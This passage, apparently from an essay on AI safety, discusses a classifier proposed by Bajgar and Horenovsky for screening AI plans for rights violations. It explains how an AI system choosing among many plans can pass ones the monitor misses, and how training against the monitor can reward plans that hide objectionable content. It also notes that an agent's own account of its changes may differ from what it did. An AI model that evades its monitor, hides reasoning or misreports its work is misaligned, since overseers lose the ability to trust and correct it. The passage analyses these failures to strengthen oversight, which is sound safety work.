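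Even an accurate classifier may give poor protection once an AI system uses it to choose plans. Suppose the classifier detects 99% of plans that would violate someone's rights. If the system considers 500 such plans, five will pass on average, and the system may prefer one of them because the violation makes its goal easier to achieve. Training the system to satisfy the classifier could make the problem worse, as the penalty on written reasoning did at Google, by rewarding plans that hide what the adjudicators would object to.

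Bajgar and Horenovsky describe their proposal as a framework rather than a technical solution, and they assume that future systems will be much better at predicting the effects of their actions. Better prediction would help with plans whose harm is hard to foresee, but not if the plan given to the classifier leaves out relevant facts. The classifier would need evidence from outside the AI system, much as a reviewer of the coding agent needs the actual file changes as well as the agent's account of them.
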